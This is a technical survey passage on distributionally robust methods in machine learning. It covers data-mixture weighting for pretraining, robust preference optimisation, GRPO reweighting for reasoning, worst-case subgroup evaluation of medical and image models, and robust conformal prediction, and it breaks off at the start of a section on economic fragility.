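Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the exponential of the average loss is the perplexity. The text comes from domains such as web pages, books and computer code, and the developer has to choose each domain's share of the training text. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used Group DRO to choose these shares, called domain weights.

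Group DRO on the raw loss would put the most weight on the least predictable domain. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on chat logs, where no model of its size gets below 2.9, and 1.5 on legal documents, where a loss of 1.0 is possible. The adversary would put more weight on the chat logs, although the model could improve much more on the legal documents. Pfohl and colleagues probably had the same problem with their oldest hospital patients. DoReMi instead uses the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of a reference model trained beforehand. If the reference model reaches 2.9 and 1.0, the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5, and the adversary puts more weight on the legal documents.

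The method has four steps:

1. train a small reference model on some initial mixture,
2. train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with Group DRO on the excess loss,
3. average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training, and
4. train the full-size model in the ordinary way on text drawn according to those averages.

In the second step, the adversary can choose any mixture of the domains, except that a thousandth of the weight stays evenly spread so that no domain disappears. Xie and colleagues then discard the robust proxy and keep only the weights. Słowik and Bottou showed that fixed weights may not reproduce a DRO solution when the loss is not convex. The adversary's weights also come from training the proxy, so only experiments can show whether they work for the full-size model.

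The Group DRO update needs nonnegative losses, so Xie and colleagues replace any negative excess loss on a token with zero before averaging. This clipping weakens the correction for unpredictable text. If the reference model has a loss of 3 on each of two tokens and the proxy has losses of 2 and 4, the models have the same average loss, but the clipped excess averages 0.5. A domain where the two models' predictions often differ can therefore keep some weight even if the proxy can't improve any further there.

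#### Results on The Pile

The main test used The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection with 22 domains and default weights its creators set by rule of thumb. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the final model had 8 billion. Training both small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. With the new weights, the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default weights. After 75,000 steps, it matched the accuracy reached with the default weights after 200,000.

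In the new mixture, the share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, which corresponds to a sample weight of about 5.4, while the share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The KL divergence between the old and new mixtures is about 1.04 nats, ten times the radius that doubled the error rate in the ten-item example. Even so, the large model's loss fell in all 22 domains, including those whose share of the text fell. The average loss over domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40, and the worst from 1.71 to 1.46.

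Improvement in every domain is surprising, given the trade-offs between groups in earlier sections. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, and that an untrained model's uniform predictions are already nearly right for very unpredictable ones. Extra text from the domains in between could then improve performance on all domains. They also tried two simpler rules, favouring domains where either the proxy's loss was high or the reference model's loss was low. Neither rule matched DoReMi's accuracy, which supports the use of excess loss.

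The results with other proxies fit less well with the idea of a single best mixture. Increasing the proxy from 70 million to 280 million parameters improved the final model, but a proxy with 1 billion parameters gave more weight to a different collection of web pages, and the final model's worst-domain loss was 1.58 instead of 1.46. This larger proxy also performed worse in every domain than an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Group DRO optimiser works less well on larger models and that several mixtures may be locally optimal.

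On GLaM, a collection with only eight domains, one run of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second run, whose reference model used the first run's weights, did about as well as a mixture that other researchers had tuned using the evaluation tasks.

#### Later comparisons

Equal weights require no search, yet they are hard to beat consistently. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a collection with seven domains. Every existing mixture method they tested, including DoReMi, had a higher average perplexity than equal weights on at least one combination, by as much as 6.9 points.

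Chen and colleagues trace these failures to each method's assumptions about how training on one domain changes the loss on another. DoReMi's update implicitly assumes that training on one domain has no effect on the loss on others. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' explanation of their gains, which depends on text from some domains helping with others. Chen and colleagues' method estimates these effects during training. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, though by only 0.27 points on average.

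Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), DoReMi had a perplexity of 3.30 on SlimPajama, much better than the 4.13 for equal weights. A scheme that adjusted the weights during training based on loss reached 3.10, almost as good as the 3.09 of the paper's own method. RegMix, which uses no adversary, scored 4.51. It trains many tiny models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and picks a mixture predicted to perform well. The version in *GEM* (2026) uses 256 models with 1 million parameters each.

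*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) includes a test in which RegMix and two other methods that fit such formulas did worse than weights set by people. The fitted formulas failed on a set of Enron emails. DoReMi averaged 38.18% in this test, close to the new method's 38.35%.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that small experiments can also mislead because they repeat their data less often. If a source contains 1 billion tokens and supplies 20% of the text, a run of 5 billion tokens uses it once, but a run of 100 billion tokens uses it 20 times. The best share in the first run may be too high for the second. Xie and colleagues trained their small models for as many steps as the large one, which avoids only part of this problem. The small models draw equally from every domain whatever the weights, so they may not repeat each domain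 as often as the large model does. Xie and colleagues also suggest stopping the small models early to save computation, which could again leave them repeating data less often than the large one.

The size of DoReMi's gain evidently depends on the baseline mixture, and The Pile's default weights may have been easy to beat.

### Preferences between responses

To teach a model people's preferences, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one an annotator chose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a reward and that the chance of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Developers can fit a separate reward model to the choices and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It scores a response as

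β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

where β is a constant. The margin is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and DPO minimises the logistic loss at that margin. With β = 0.1, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's gives a margin of 0.14 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626.

#### Adversaries that change the data

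The DPO loss is an average over pairs, so any of the balls from earlier sections can surround the empirical distribution of pairs. Xu et al. (2025) used KL and Wasserstein balls to train a model for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. Under the KL ball's exponential tilting with λ = 1, a pair with a margin of −3 gets 20 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. The pair with the negative margin may reflect the views of an underrepresented group, or its annotator may have clicked the wrong response.

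Mandal and co-authors (2025) applied DRO both to DPO and to the older method that uses a reward model. According to Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Mandal's team used total variation and Wasserstein distances. Total variation is half the average of |w − 1|, which equals the fraction of the total weight that the adversary moves. In the ten-item example, an adversary with a total variation of 0.2 can move a fifth of the weight from correct items to errors, which again raises the error rate from 20% to 40%.

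Sahu and Wells replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. They build on an algorithm called REBEL, which repeatedly

1. samples two responses from the current model,
2. scores both with a reward model, and
3. adjusts the language model so that the log of the ratio between the two probabilities changes by η times the difference in reward.

If the first response scores 0.6 higher and the step size η is 0.5, the target is a rise of 0.3 in the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities, which multiplies the ratio by 1.35 in favor of the first response. The adversary changes the distribution of prompts and response pairs within a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball.

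Sahu and Wells prove that, under idealised conditions that include rewards being linear in known features, the squared error of the estimated parameters shrinks like d/n, for d parameters and n data points. Earlier bounds for robust DPO shrank like √(d/n). With a hundred times as much data, the new bound falls by a factor of 100 and the old one by a factor of 10. The same proof gives the faster rate for Xu and co-authors' methods, so the improvement comes from better analysis, not the new algorithm.

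They tested their method on two of Xu and co-authors' benchmarks, one on emotions and one that combines several objectives, and added a third on helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that it beat both robust and ordinary baselines on mixtures of preferences absent from training.

#### Adversaries that change the labels

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and responses fixed and let the adversary change the recorded preference. Their data consist of ranked lists of responses. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which fills first place with probability proportional to the exponential of each response's score, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. For each list, the adversary may move a probability of up to ρ from the recorded ranking to any others. Hence

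robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the recorded ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking of a set of responses lists them in ascending order of the model's current scores. This means it can be found with a single sort instead of a search through every possible ranking, of which there are about 3.6 million for ten responses.

With two responses, this is DPO with an uncertain label. At a margin of 2, the DPO loss is 0.127 and the loss with the label reversed is 2.127, so with ρ = 0.1 the robust loss is 0.327. The robust loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and rises beyond it, which discourages extreme confidence. If the margin is negative, the recorded order already has the higher loss, so the adversary changes nothing. The robust loss therefore never pushes the model towards a recorded label more strongly than DPO does, whereas a KL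 ball can greatly increase the weight on a mislabelled pair.

Wu and colleagues report that their method largely preserves performance when the labels are clean and helps most when severe errors affect the top of the ranking. In another experiment, a reward model ranked responses that the language model generated during training. The robust loss made longer lists more reliable and improved the ratings from the reward model and GPT-4. Under their bound for fixed lists, halving the optimisation error takes four times as much data, compared with about sixteen times in Mandal and co-authors' analysis, though the two analyses use different adversaries.

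In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) start from the estimated probability that people prefer one response to another. They do not assume that each response has a single reward, because preferences can be circular or vary between annotators. The learner maximises its worst-case win rate against an adversary that picks competing responses and changes these probabilities within a KL ball.

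Changing a 55% preference to an even split requires a shift of 0.005 nats, but doing the same to a 90% preference requires 0.51 nats, about a hundred times as much. The adversary can therefore overturn narrow majorities with small shifts, and the learner does better by not relying on them. In a summarisation test, language models acting as judges preferred the robust model to its non-robust counterpart in five of six settings. Ahmed and colleagues report comparable performance under the original preferences and caution that the experiments do not verify the guarantee.

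| Method | What the adversary changes | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and co-authors | Distribution of preference pairs (KL or Wasserstein) | New mixtures of preferences |
| Mandal and co-authors | Distribution of prompts or preference data (total variation or Wasserstein) | Tasks unlike the training data |
| Sahu and Wells | Distribution of prompts and response pairs (KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein) | New mixtures of preferences, new dataset |
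| Wu and colleagues | Ranking of each list (total variation) | Corrupted rankings |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Probability of each preference (KL) | Altered preference probabilities, outside judges |

These methods can't be ranked by their published results, because each protects against a different change. It is also uncertain how much they reduce average performance. Wu and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues find little reduction, but success on new mixtures of preferences does not show how much performance a model loses when preferences stay the same. The judgments of language models used as evaluators may also differ from those of the people the trained model will serve.

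### Reasoning problems

When a program can check answers, a model can learn from its own attempts without human labels. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and one of four attempts succeeds, the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

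Standard GRPO gives all problems the same weight and the same number of attempts. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a change to each. For both changes, they sorted problems into groups that shift during training, based on how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, with bins from 0–10% to 90–100%.

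#### Reweighting problems

The first adversary multiplies the advantages in each bin by a bin weight, which has roughly the same effect as sampling some bins more often. The weight grows exponentially with the bin's recent average loss, as in Group DRO. The average is used because the total would favour bins simply for containing more problems.

The loss in this rule is the quantity that GRPO minimises plus a small penalty for moving away from the original model, not the failure rate. Advantages average zero within each problem, so before an update this loss is close to zero whether the model always fails, always succeeds or has mixed results. The rule therefore does not directly push the adversary to concentrate on impossible problems.

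Later in training, the adversary mostly favoured the bins with success rates between 60% and 90%. Some of the paper's captions label the highest bins as hard, but by the paper's definition they contain the problems that the model solves most often. Early in training, the adversary favoured problems that were more solvable than the average problem in the data. This eventually reversed slightly, but only with the largest model.

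#### Reallocating attempts

The second adversary varies the number of attempts between bins while keeping the average at four. The argument for doing so is that extra attempts reduce the noise in the gradient more for some problems than for others. Suppose n attempts at a problem give a variance of v/n. With a price μ per attempt, the best choice minimises v/n + μn, which gives

n = √(v/μ)

If two equally large bins have v = 1 and v = 9, they should get 2 and 6 attempts per problem. The average variance is then 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four attempts each. Since v is unknown, the algorithm learns from observed losses, and it chooses whole numbers that use the budget exactly. On an estimate of the noise from training logs, this allocation did 23% to 37% better than an equal one. The allocator's stated objective is to lower the learner's loss, so it is more like a budget planner than an opponent,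 although Panaganti and colleagues call it an adversary.

The plots show about 2 attempts per problem in some bins and 12 in others. Panaganti and colleagues write that, at one point, bins with less than 20% of the problems received over 80% of the budget. With an overall average of four attempts per problem, those bins would need an average of more than 16, which is above the 12 in the plots, so the 80% figure probably compares attempts per problem, not total attempts.

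#### Gains on mathematics

They trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,100 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset. The tests covered mathematics and science. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight attempts was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
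| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains range from 4.9 to 7.4 points, which the paper expresses as relative gains of 9% to 13%. The average accuracy of a single attempt also rose on every benchmark and at every size, so neither change visibly reduced ordinary performance. These gains ranged from tiny to large. On the MATH 500 benchmark, reweighting raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50.6% to 63.2% but the largest model's only from 73.5% to 76.2%.

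Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate, and they did not test the two changes together. The main results omit worst-group accuracy, which Group DRO usually aims to improve. In a smaller study on the MATH dataset, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with DRO over fixed classes of problems and 39.6% with the new reweighting rule.

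### When training cannot reduce a high loss

DoReMi deals with unpredictable text by subtracting the reference model's loss, so it depends on that model being good. If the initial mixture contains very little text in some dialect, the reference model will predict the dialect badly too. The excess loss will then be small, and the adversary will not increase the dialect's weight even though more text would help. A second run with a new reference model corrects this only if the first run increased the dialect's share.

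Preference data have no such reference. On pairs where people split 60 to 40, even a model that knew the proportions would have an average logistic loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 where they split 95 to 5. An adversary in a KL ball therefore puts more weight on contested pairs, although the model may have nothing left to learn from them. In Sahu and Wells's method, the target comes from a reward model, so an erratic reward model could keep the loss high and increase the weight in the same way. Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating the label as uncertain, but they use the same ρ for every list, which also reduces the model's confidence in clear preferences.

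GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all of the model's attempts fail, because their advantages are all zero. It can therefore miss problems that the model could learn but rarely solves. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, four attempts include a success only 4% of the time, and twelve attempts 11% of the time. Panaganti and colleagues' budget planner took attempts away from the least solvable bin, which makes such successes even rarer.

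Wrong answer keys are a separate danger because they mark correct answers as failures and can reward mistakes. If one attempt in four makes a mistake that matches the key, that attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and a larger bin weight would reinforce the mistake further. Panaganti and colleagues list sensitivity to noisy rewards among the problems they leave to future work.

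## Certifying a finished model: drug dosing and image classifiers

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually cannot retrain it, but it can ask how much worse the model might do on patients unlike those in the test set. Because the model is fixed, the adversary reweights the test set instead of the training set, so the analyst no longer has to optimise a neural network against it. The remaining difficulty is statistical, because the analyst has to find the group on which the model does worst using a limited sample, where a group's high error rate may be due to chance.

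### The worst share of the population

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) have the analyst choose a set of attributes Z, such as age and race, and a minimum share α of the population. The worst case is the highest average loss among all groups that make up at least α of the population and are selected using Z alone. This selection cannot distinguish between two people with the same attributes. If μ(Z) is the average loss among people with attributes Z, the worst case is the CVaR of μ(Z). It can be calculated from the dual formula for CVaR by replacing the individual losses with μ(Z), and the threshold η marks where the worst share begins.

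Suppose a population has five equally large strata with error rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, for an overall rate of 20%. If Z is the stratum, the worst 40% of people are those in the last two strata, and their average error rate is 35%. If Z instead covers everything about a case, including the correct answer, the adversary can pick out individual errors. The worst 40% then contain every error in the population, and their error rate is 50%.

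| Minimum share α | Adversary picks strata | Adversary picks individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 53.3% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 35% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 100% |

An analyst who cannot settle on a share can set a maximum tolerable loss instead. Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest share for which the worst-case loss is still tolerable, and call it a certificate of robustness. In the example, α* is about 0.53 for a tolerable error rate of 30%. The adversary takes the two worst strata and two thirds of the next one, and their combined error rate is (0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.133 × 15%)/0.533 = 30%. Every larger group defined by strata has an error rate of at most 30%. A smaller α* is better because the certificate then covers smaller groups. If the adversary can pick individual errors, α* rises to 0.67.

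The choice of Z therefore determines how pessimistic the worst-case estimate is. If the attributes are unrelated to the errors, such as the last digit of a phone number, the worst case is 20% at every share and the certificate looks perfect. Using too few attributes can also hide a problem. In a set of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that a model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age or race alone.

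### Estimating the tail

The test set contains each person's loss but not μ(Z), the average loss of everyone with that person's attributes. When Z has many attributes, hardly any two people share the same values, so the analyst has to estimate μ(Z) with a second model. Li and colleagues' procedure has two stages:

1. on one part of the test set, train a model to predict the loss from Z, and
2. on the rest, compute the tail average of the predicted losses with the dual formula.

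Errors in the prediction model carry over to this plug-in estimate. Machine-learning methods tend to pull predictions towards the mean. If they pull the five error rates halfway towards 20%, the two worst strata have predicted rates of 25% and 30%, and the plug-in estimate is 27.5% instead of 35%. Noise in the predictions has the opposite effect. If all five strata really have an error rate of 20% but the predictions range from 10% to 30%, the estimate is again 27.5%, which is too high.

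The correction compares predicted and actual losses among the people whom the first stage puts in the worst share:

corrected estimate = tail average of the predictions + average of (actual loss − predicted loss) in the predicted worst share

In the example with shrunken predictions, the actual error rate in the two selected strata is 35%, so the correction adds 7.5 points and recovers the right answer. In the noisy example, it subtracts 7.5 points. To use all the data, the procedure divides the test set into several parts, uses each part once for the second stage, and averages the results.

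After the correction, only mistakes about who belongs in the worst share still cause error. If the predictions are off by at most δ, these mistakes affect only people whose true risk is within about δ of the threshold. Their share of the population is usually proportional to δ, and each mistake adds at most about δ, so the total error is of order δ². Li and colleagues prove that ordinary confidence intervals are valid for large samples if δ shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. With n = 10,000, n^(−1/3) is 0.046 and its square is 0.002, well below the usual scale of sampling noise, 1/√n = 0.01.

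The remaining error tends to make the model look better than it is. Apart from sampling noise, the corrected estimate is the actual average loss of the people selected in the first stage, which cannot exceed that of the worst group of the same size. If the first stage mistakenly selects the strata with error rates of 15% and 40%, the corrected estimate is only 27.5%. A low worst-case estimate may therefore mean either that the model has no weak group or that the predictor failed to find one.

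#### A dispute about the threshold

At about the same time, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) published an estimator for a closely related problem in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. They estimate the threshold η together with the predicted losses, then keep it fixed when they compute the tail average on the remaining data. Li and colleagues instead search for the best η again on the remaining data. They argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues do not correct the error that comes from fixing η, and that they make a mistake in the proof of their main theorem.

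A direct calculation suggests that the estimator is sound, whatever the faults of the proof. The correct threshold η minimises the dual formula, which is flat at its minimum, so a small error in η has little effect. For example, if risks are spread evenly between 0% and 40% and α is 0.4, the correct threshold is 24% and the worst case is 32%. A threshold of 26% gives 32.1%. The two theorems also give the same limiting variance in the setting they share. The dispute should therefore make little practical difference if both methods predict the losses equally well.

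Estimation is even harder when a treatment's effect on any one person can't be observed. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) studies the average effect of a treatment on the people it helps least. Because each person either receives the treatment or does not, the data can give only bounds on this average.

### Warfarin doses

The right dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and a wrong dose is dangerous. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicted the dose better on average than several more complicated methods. Li and colleagues used the same data, from 4,788 patients, to test whether linear regression also performed well on the patients whose doses it predicted least accurately. They compared it with ridge regression and two decision-tree methods, XGBoost and random forests. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose, and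 Z contained every recorded feature, including genetic markers and other illnesses.

Linear regression did about as well as the other three models at every share tested, down to 5%. The researchers prefer it because it is also the simplest. But all four models did badly in absolute terms. In the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average, which corresponds to a typical error about 2.4 times as large.

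The results do not show whether a better model could help these patients. Four quite different methods deteriorated in the same way, so the recorded features may not contain enough information to determine some patients' doses, as with the oldest hospital patients in Pfohl and colleagues' study.

### Satellite images

Li and colleagues' other experiment used Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images in which a model has to recognise 62 types of building and land use. The models trained on images taken up to 2013, and the question was which of them would do best on images from 2016 to 2018. Three were neural networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

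- DenseNet ERM, with ordinary training,
- DenseNet IRM, whose training penalises features that call for different classifiers in different domains, and
- DPN-68, a network with another architecture.

The fourth model was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The fourth model's parameters were a weighted average of the original CLIP parameters (60%) and those of a version trained further on the satellite images (40%). Li and colleagues chose this mixture because its accuracy on the older images was close to that of the other models.

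They predicted each model's loss from an image's location, region, year and cloud cover, using only the older images. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP model had the lowest worst-case loss, and its advantage grew as the share became smaller. When they added the correct label to Z, worst-case loss became much higher for every model. The table gives accuracy in per cent followed by average loss.

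| Model | Older images | 2016–2018 | 2016–2018, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP mixture | 61 / 2.78 | 56 / 2.84 | 38 / 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61 / 2.78 | 53 / 3.50 | 33 / 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59 / 2.44 | 51 / 2.94 | 31 / 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61 / 2.75 | 53 / 3.55 | 31 / 5.61 |

The model that came first in the worst-case ranking later did best, but the comparison was partly artificial. The CLIP model's average loss on the older images was 1.6, against 2.4 to 2.8 for the other models, so comparing average losses would have selected it too. Li and colleagues wanted models that could not be distinguished by average performance, so they raised the CLIP model's average loss to match the worst competitor's. They did this by changing its temperature, a constant that controls how confident the predicted probabilities are without changing the predicted class.

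This adjustment may itself have improved the worst case. The CLIP model's loss rose by only 0.06 on the newer images although its accuracy fell by five points, which suggests that its probabilities had become very even, and this prevents very high losses. A model that gave all 62 classes the same probability would have a loss of log 62 = 4.13 on every image, less than the 4.46 to 5.61 of the other three models on African images. Accuracy is better evidence because it does not depend on the temperature, and the CLIP model was five to seven points more accurate than the others on African images.

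### A sepsis model at a second hospital

The CLIP experiment tests whether the worst case ranks models correctly, but not whether the worst-case number is realistic. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested whether the number is realistic for a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had data on 278,947 emergency patients from one hospital, 2.1% of whom had sepsis, and set aside 10,000 for evaluation. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered a certain lab test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first.

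They represent such a difference by letting the adversary change how doctors order tests but not who the patients are. The adversary must select the same share of patients from every combination of demographics and disease status. Within each combination, it can select more of those who had the test or more of those who did not. Without this restriction, the worst case for their model involved patients of quite different ages.

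The worst 39% of patients under this restriction had a test-ordering rate of 23%, the same as at the second hospital. The model's estimated accuracy for this group nearly equalled its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well within the 95% confidence interval. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and Subbaswamy and colleagues needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose which share of patients to examine. Accuracy is also a weak test for a rare disease, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 97.9% of the time.

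The link between having sepsis and having had the test weakened as the worst group got smaller. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, a limitation the developer could state in a warning label.

### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

A worst-case error rate describes a model as a whole, but a doctor also needs to know how far to trust a particular prediction. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, known as the coverage. For 90% coverage, one

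1. gives every possible answer a score that is higher the less likely the model considers it, such as the negative logarithm of its probability,
2. computes the score of the correct answer for each example in a validation set,
3. takes as the threshold the score that about 90% of these examples do not exceed, and
4. for a new input, returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same population as the validation set, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any rank among the validation scores. The prediction set then contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, after a small adjustment for sample size. This holds for any model, although a poor one will need large prediction sets.

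A distribution shift breaks the guarantee. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, restore it for every shift in an f-divergence ball by raising the threshold. A set either contains the correct answer or misses it, so this is a loss of 0 or 1. As in Hu and colleagues' proof about error rates, the adversary's best reply gives one weight to all misses and another to all hits. If the miss rate on the validation data is m, raising it to 10% requires a KL divergence of

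0.1 log(0.1/m) + 0.9 log(0.9/(1 − m))

For a radius of 0.05, this gives m = 3.1%, so keeping 90% coverage under any such shift requires calibrating at about 96.9%. The adversary then gives each miss a weight of 3.2 and each hit a weight of 0.93. With calibration at 90%, coverage could fall to 79%.

The required level depends only on the type of divergence, the radius and the target coverage, so it is the same for every model and dataset. Finding it takes a one-dimensional search. The guarantee covers changes in the inputs and in how the answers depend on them. If the actual shift exceeds the radius, coverage declines gradually.

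Large radii are impractical, however. At a radius of 1 nat, the allowed miss rate on the validation data is about 2 in a million, so setting the threshold would require more than half a million validation examples. The arithmetic is simpler and stricter when the shift is measured in total variation. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies these methods to safe planning, states that a shift of r lowers coverage by at most r. Keeping 90% coverage therefore means calibrating at 90% plus r. At r = 10% that is 100%, so the set has to include every answer that scores at least as high as the lowest score a correct answer can have.

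#### Finding a radius in the validation data

Cauchois and colleagues also propose ways to choose the radius, assuming that future data may differ from the validation set about as much as parts of that set differ from each other. One method draws random directions in the space of input features. For each direction, it finds the slice with the lowest coverage among those that hold at least a minimum share of the data, such as a third. It then raises the threshold until that slice has the desired coverage in most directions, for example 95%. A faster method uses regression to find a single direction in which the scores rise, and protects against shifts in that direction.

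Both methods choose the threshold first and then compute the corresponding radius. The radius only describes which other shifts the same threshold protects against, and does not change the resulting sets.

Tests on nine regression datasets simulated shifts by giving more weight to examples at one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Standard intervals with a 95% target often covered less than that, sometimes much less, even under small shifts. Using a chi-squared radius of 0.01, which means calibrating at about 97%, raised average coverage above 95% on five of the datasets. The guarantee did not apply to those five because their shifts were all larger than the radius, with divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 in four cases and 3.65 in the fifth. These shifts were evidently much less harmful than the worst ones of the same size.

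For a more natural test, Cauchois and colleagues used new test sets that other researchers had built for three image benchmarks by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Standard prediction sets covered the correct label for only 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage on all three benchmarks, whichever method they used to choose the radius, and were not much larger than the standard ones.

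#### Work since 2025

An f-divergence ball has the same limitation here as in training, because it cannot represent scores that never occur in the validation data. Recent work therefore also uses Lévy–Prokhorov balls, which let a small fraction of the data move anywhere and the rest move a short distance. If up to 3% of the scores can move anywhere and the rest can rise by at most 0.2, one calibrates at 93% and adds 0.2 to the threshold.

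*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares five methods that allow for distribution shift, using ImageNet images with artificial corruptions of increasing severity. Standard conformal prediction sets fell below their 90% coverage target at every severity. The other methods kept higher coverage, but all did worse as severity increased. A fixed shift budget eventually became too small, and a larger one made the sets larger.

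Coverage of 90% is an average over everyone, so it can also hide a group with much lower coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) describes worst-case methods as conservative and instead studies how far a shift lowers coverage for particular inputs.

Researchers have also applied the idea outside image classification. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a controller predicts a system's path, adds a margin that allows for a shift, and triggers a safety override if any path within the margin would break a rule. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a 7-billion-parameter language model for 88% coverage on grade-school mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Coverage stayed above the total-variation bound even on graduate-level science questions, but this is a weak test if the total-variation distance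 is large, because the bound is then far below 88%.

### Justifying a share or a radius

None of these methods can derive the right amount of robustness from theory. Cauchois and colleagues call their way of choosing it heuristic and leave the right level as an open question. An analyst can instead base the choice on a group, a standard of performance, a past shift or unlabelled data.

The easiest robustness level to explain is the population share of the smallest group that deserves protection. Among warfarin patients aged 50 or over, the smallest racial group makes up about 5% of the data, so Li and colleagues suggest α = 5%. The same reasoning works for prediction sets. A group that makes up half of the population can have at most twice the overall miss rate, so calibrating at 95% guarantees 90% coverage for every such group. Converting that share into a KL radius would be a serious mistake,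 because keeping 90% coverage throughout the corresponding ball, with a radius of 0.693 nats, would require calibrating at 99.996%.

Sample size limits how small the share can be. The worst 5% of 1,000 test patients are only 50 people, and the first stage has to identify them from noisy losses. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the predictor may smooth over rare groups with high losses, which would hide the groups that a small α should reveal.

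Someone who starts from a standard of performance would use α* instead. The tolerable loss could be set at the loss of whatever the model would replace. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple score that doctors already use, on the groups where the model did worst. The model was more accurate at every share. The comparison was demanding because the adversary had chosen the groups to maximize the model's loss.

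Past shifts can show that a radius is too small. A fall in coverage from 90% to 80% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.044 nats, so any ball that contains the shift to the new ImageNet images must have at least that radius. The actual divergence could be much higher, because this calculation uses only the change in the miss rate. Researchers had tried to reproduce the original dataset exactly, so a model that moves to a different country or hospital probably needs a larger radius.

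Unlabelled data from the new population would narrow the choice further. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage, averaged over all target levels, is at most the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores times the highest density of the old scores. The paper uses unlabelled data to adjust for the shift. However, new inputs alone cannot show whether their correct answers have changed. If the same symptoms now indicate a different disease, the unlabelled records may look the same as before.

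No choice of share or radius makes up for events absent from the test set. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of evaluating an intensive care model with data from an emergency department, where some relevant events cannot occur.

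## Economic findings that change when a few observations are removed

The earlier sections mostly covered how much harm a shift of a given size could do. We can also look for the smallest shift that would cause a given harm, as Li and colleagues did with α*, the smallest share of a population on which a model's loss is still tolerable. In an economic study, the harm is usually a change in the sign of the estimated effect, since a government that funds a loan programme to raise profits would not want one that lowers them.

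### The smallest shift that brings an effect to zero

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the fragility of an estimate by

s = exp(−D)

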